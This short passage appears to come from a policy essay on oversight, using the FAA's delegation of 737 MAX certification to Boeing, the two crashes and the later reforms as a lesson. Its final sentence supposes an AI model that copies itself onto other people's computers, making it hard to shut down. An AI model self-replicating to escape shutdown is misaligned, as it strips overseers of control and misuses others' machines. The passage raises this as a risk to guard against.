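Aviation shows that oversight captured by industry can recover, but that people can die before it does. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Congressional investigators then published what had gone wrong, and in 2020 Congress gave the agency more control over the employees who certify planes on its behalf. The agency was able to ground the aircraft after the second crash because planes have to land, but officials would find it much harder to shut down an AI model that had copied itself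 onto other people's computers.
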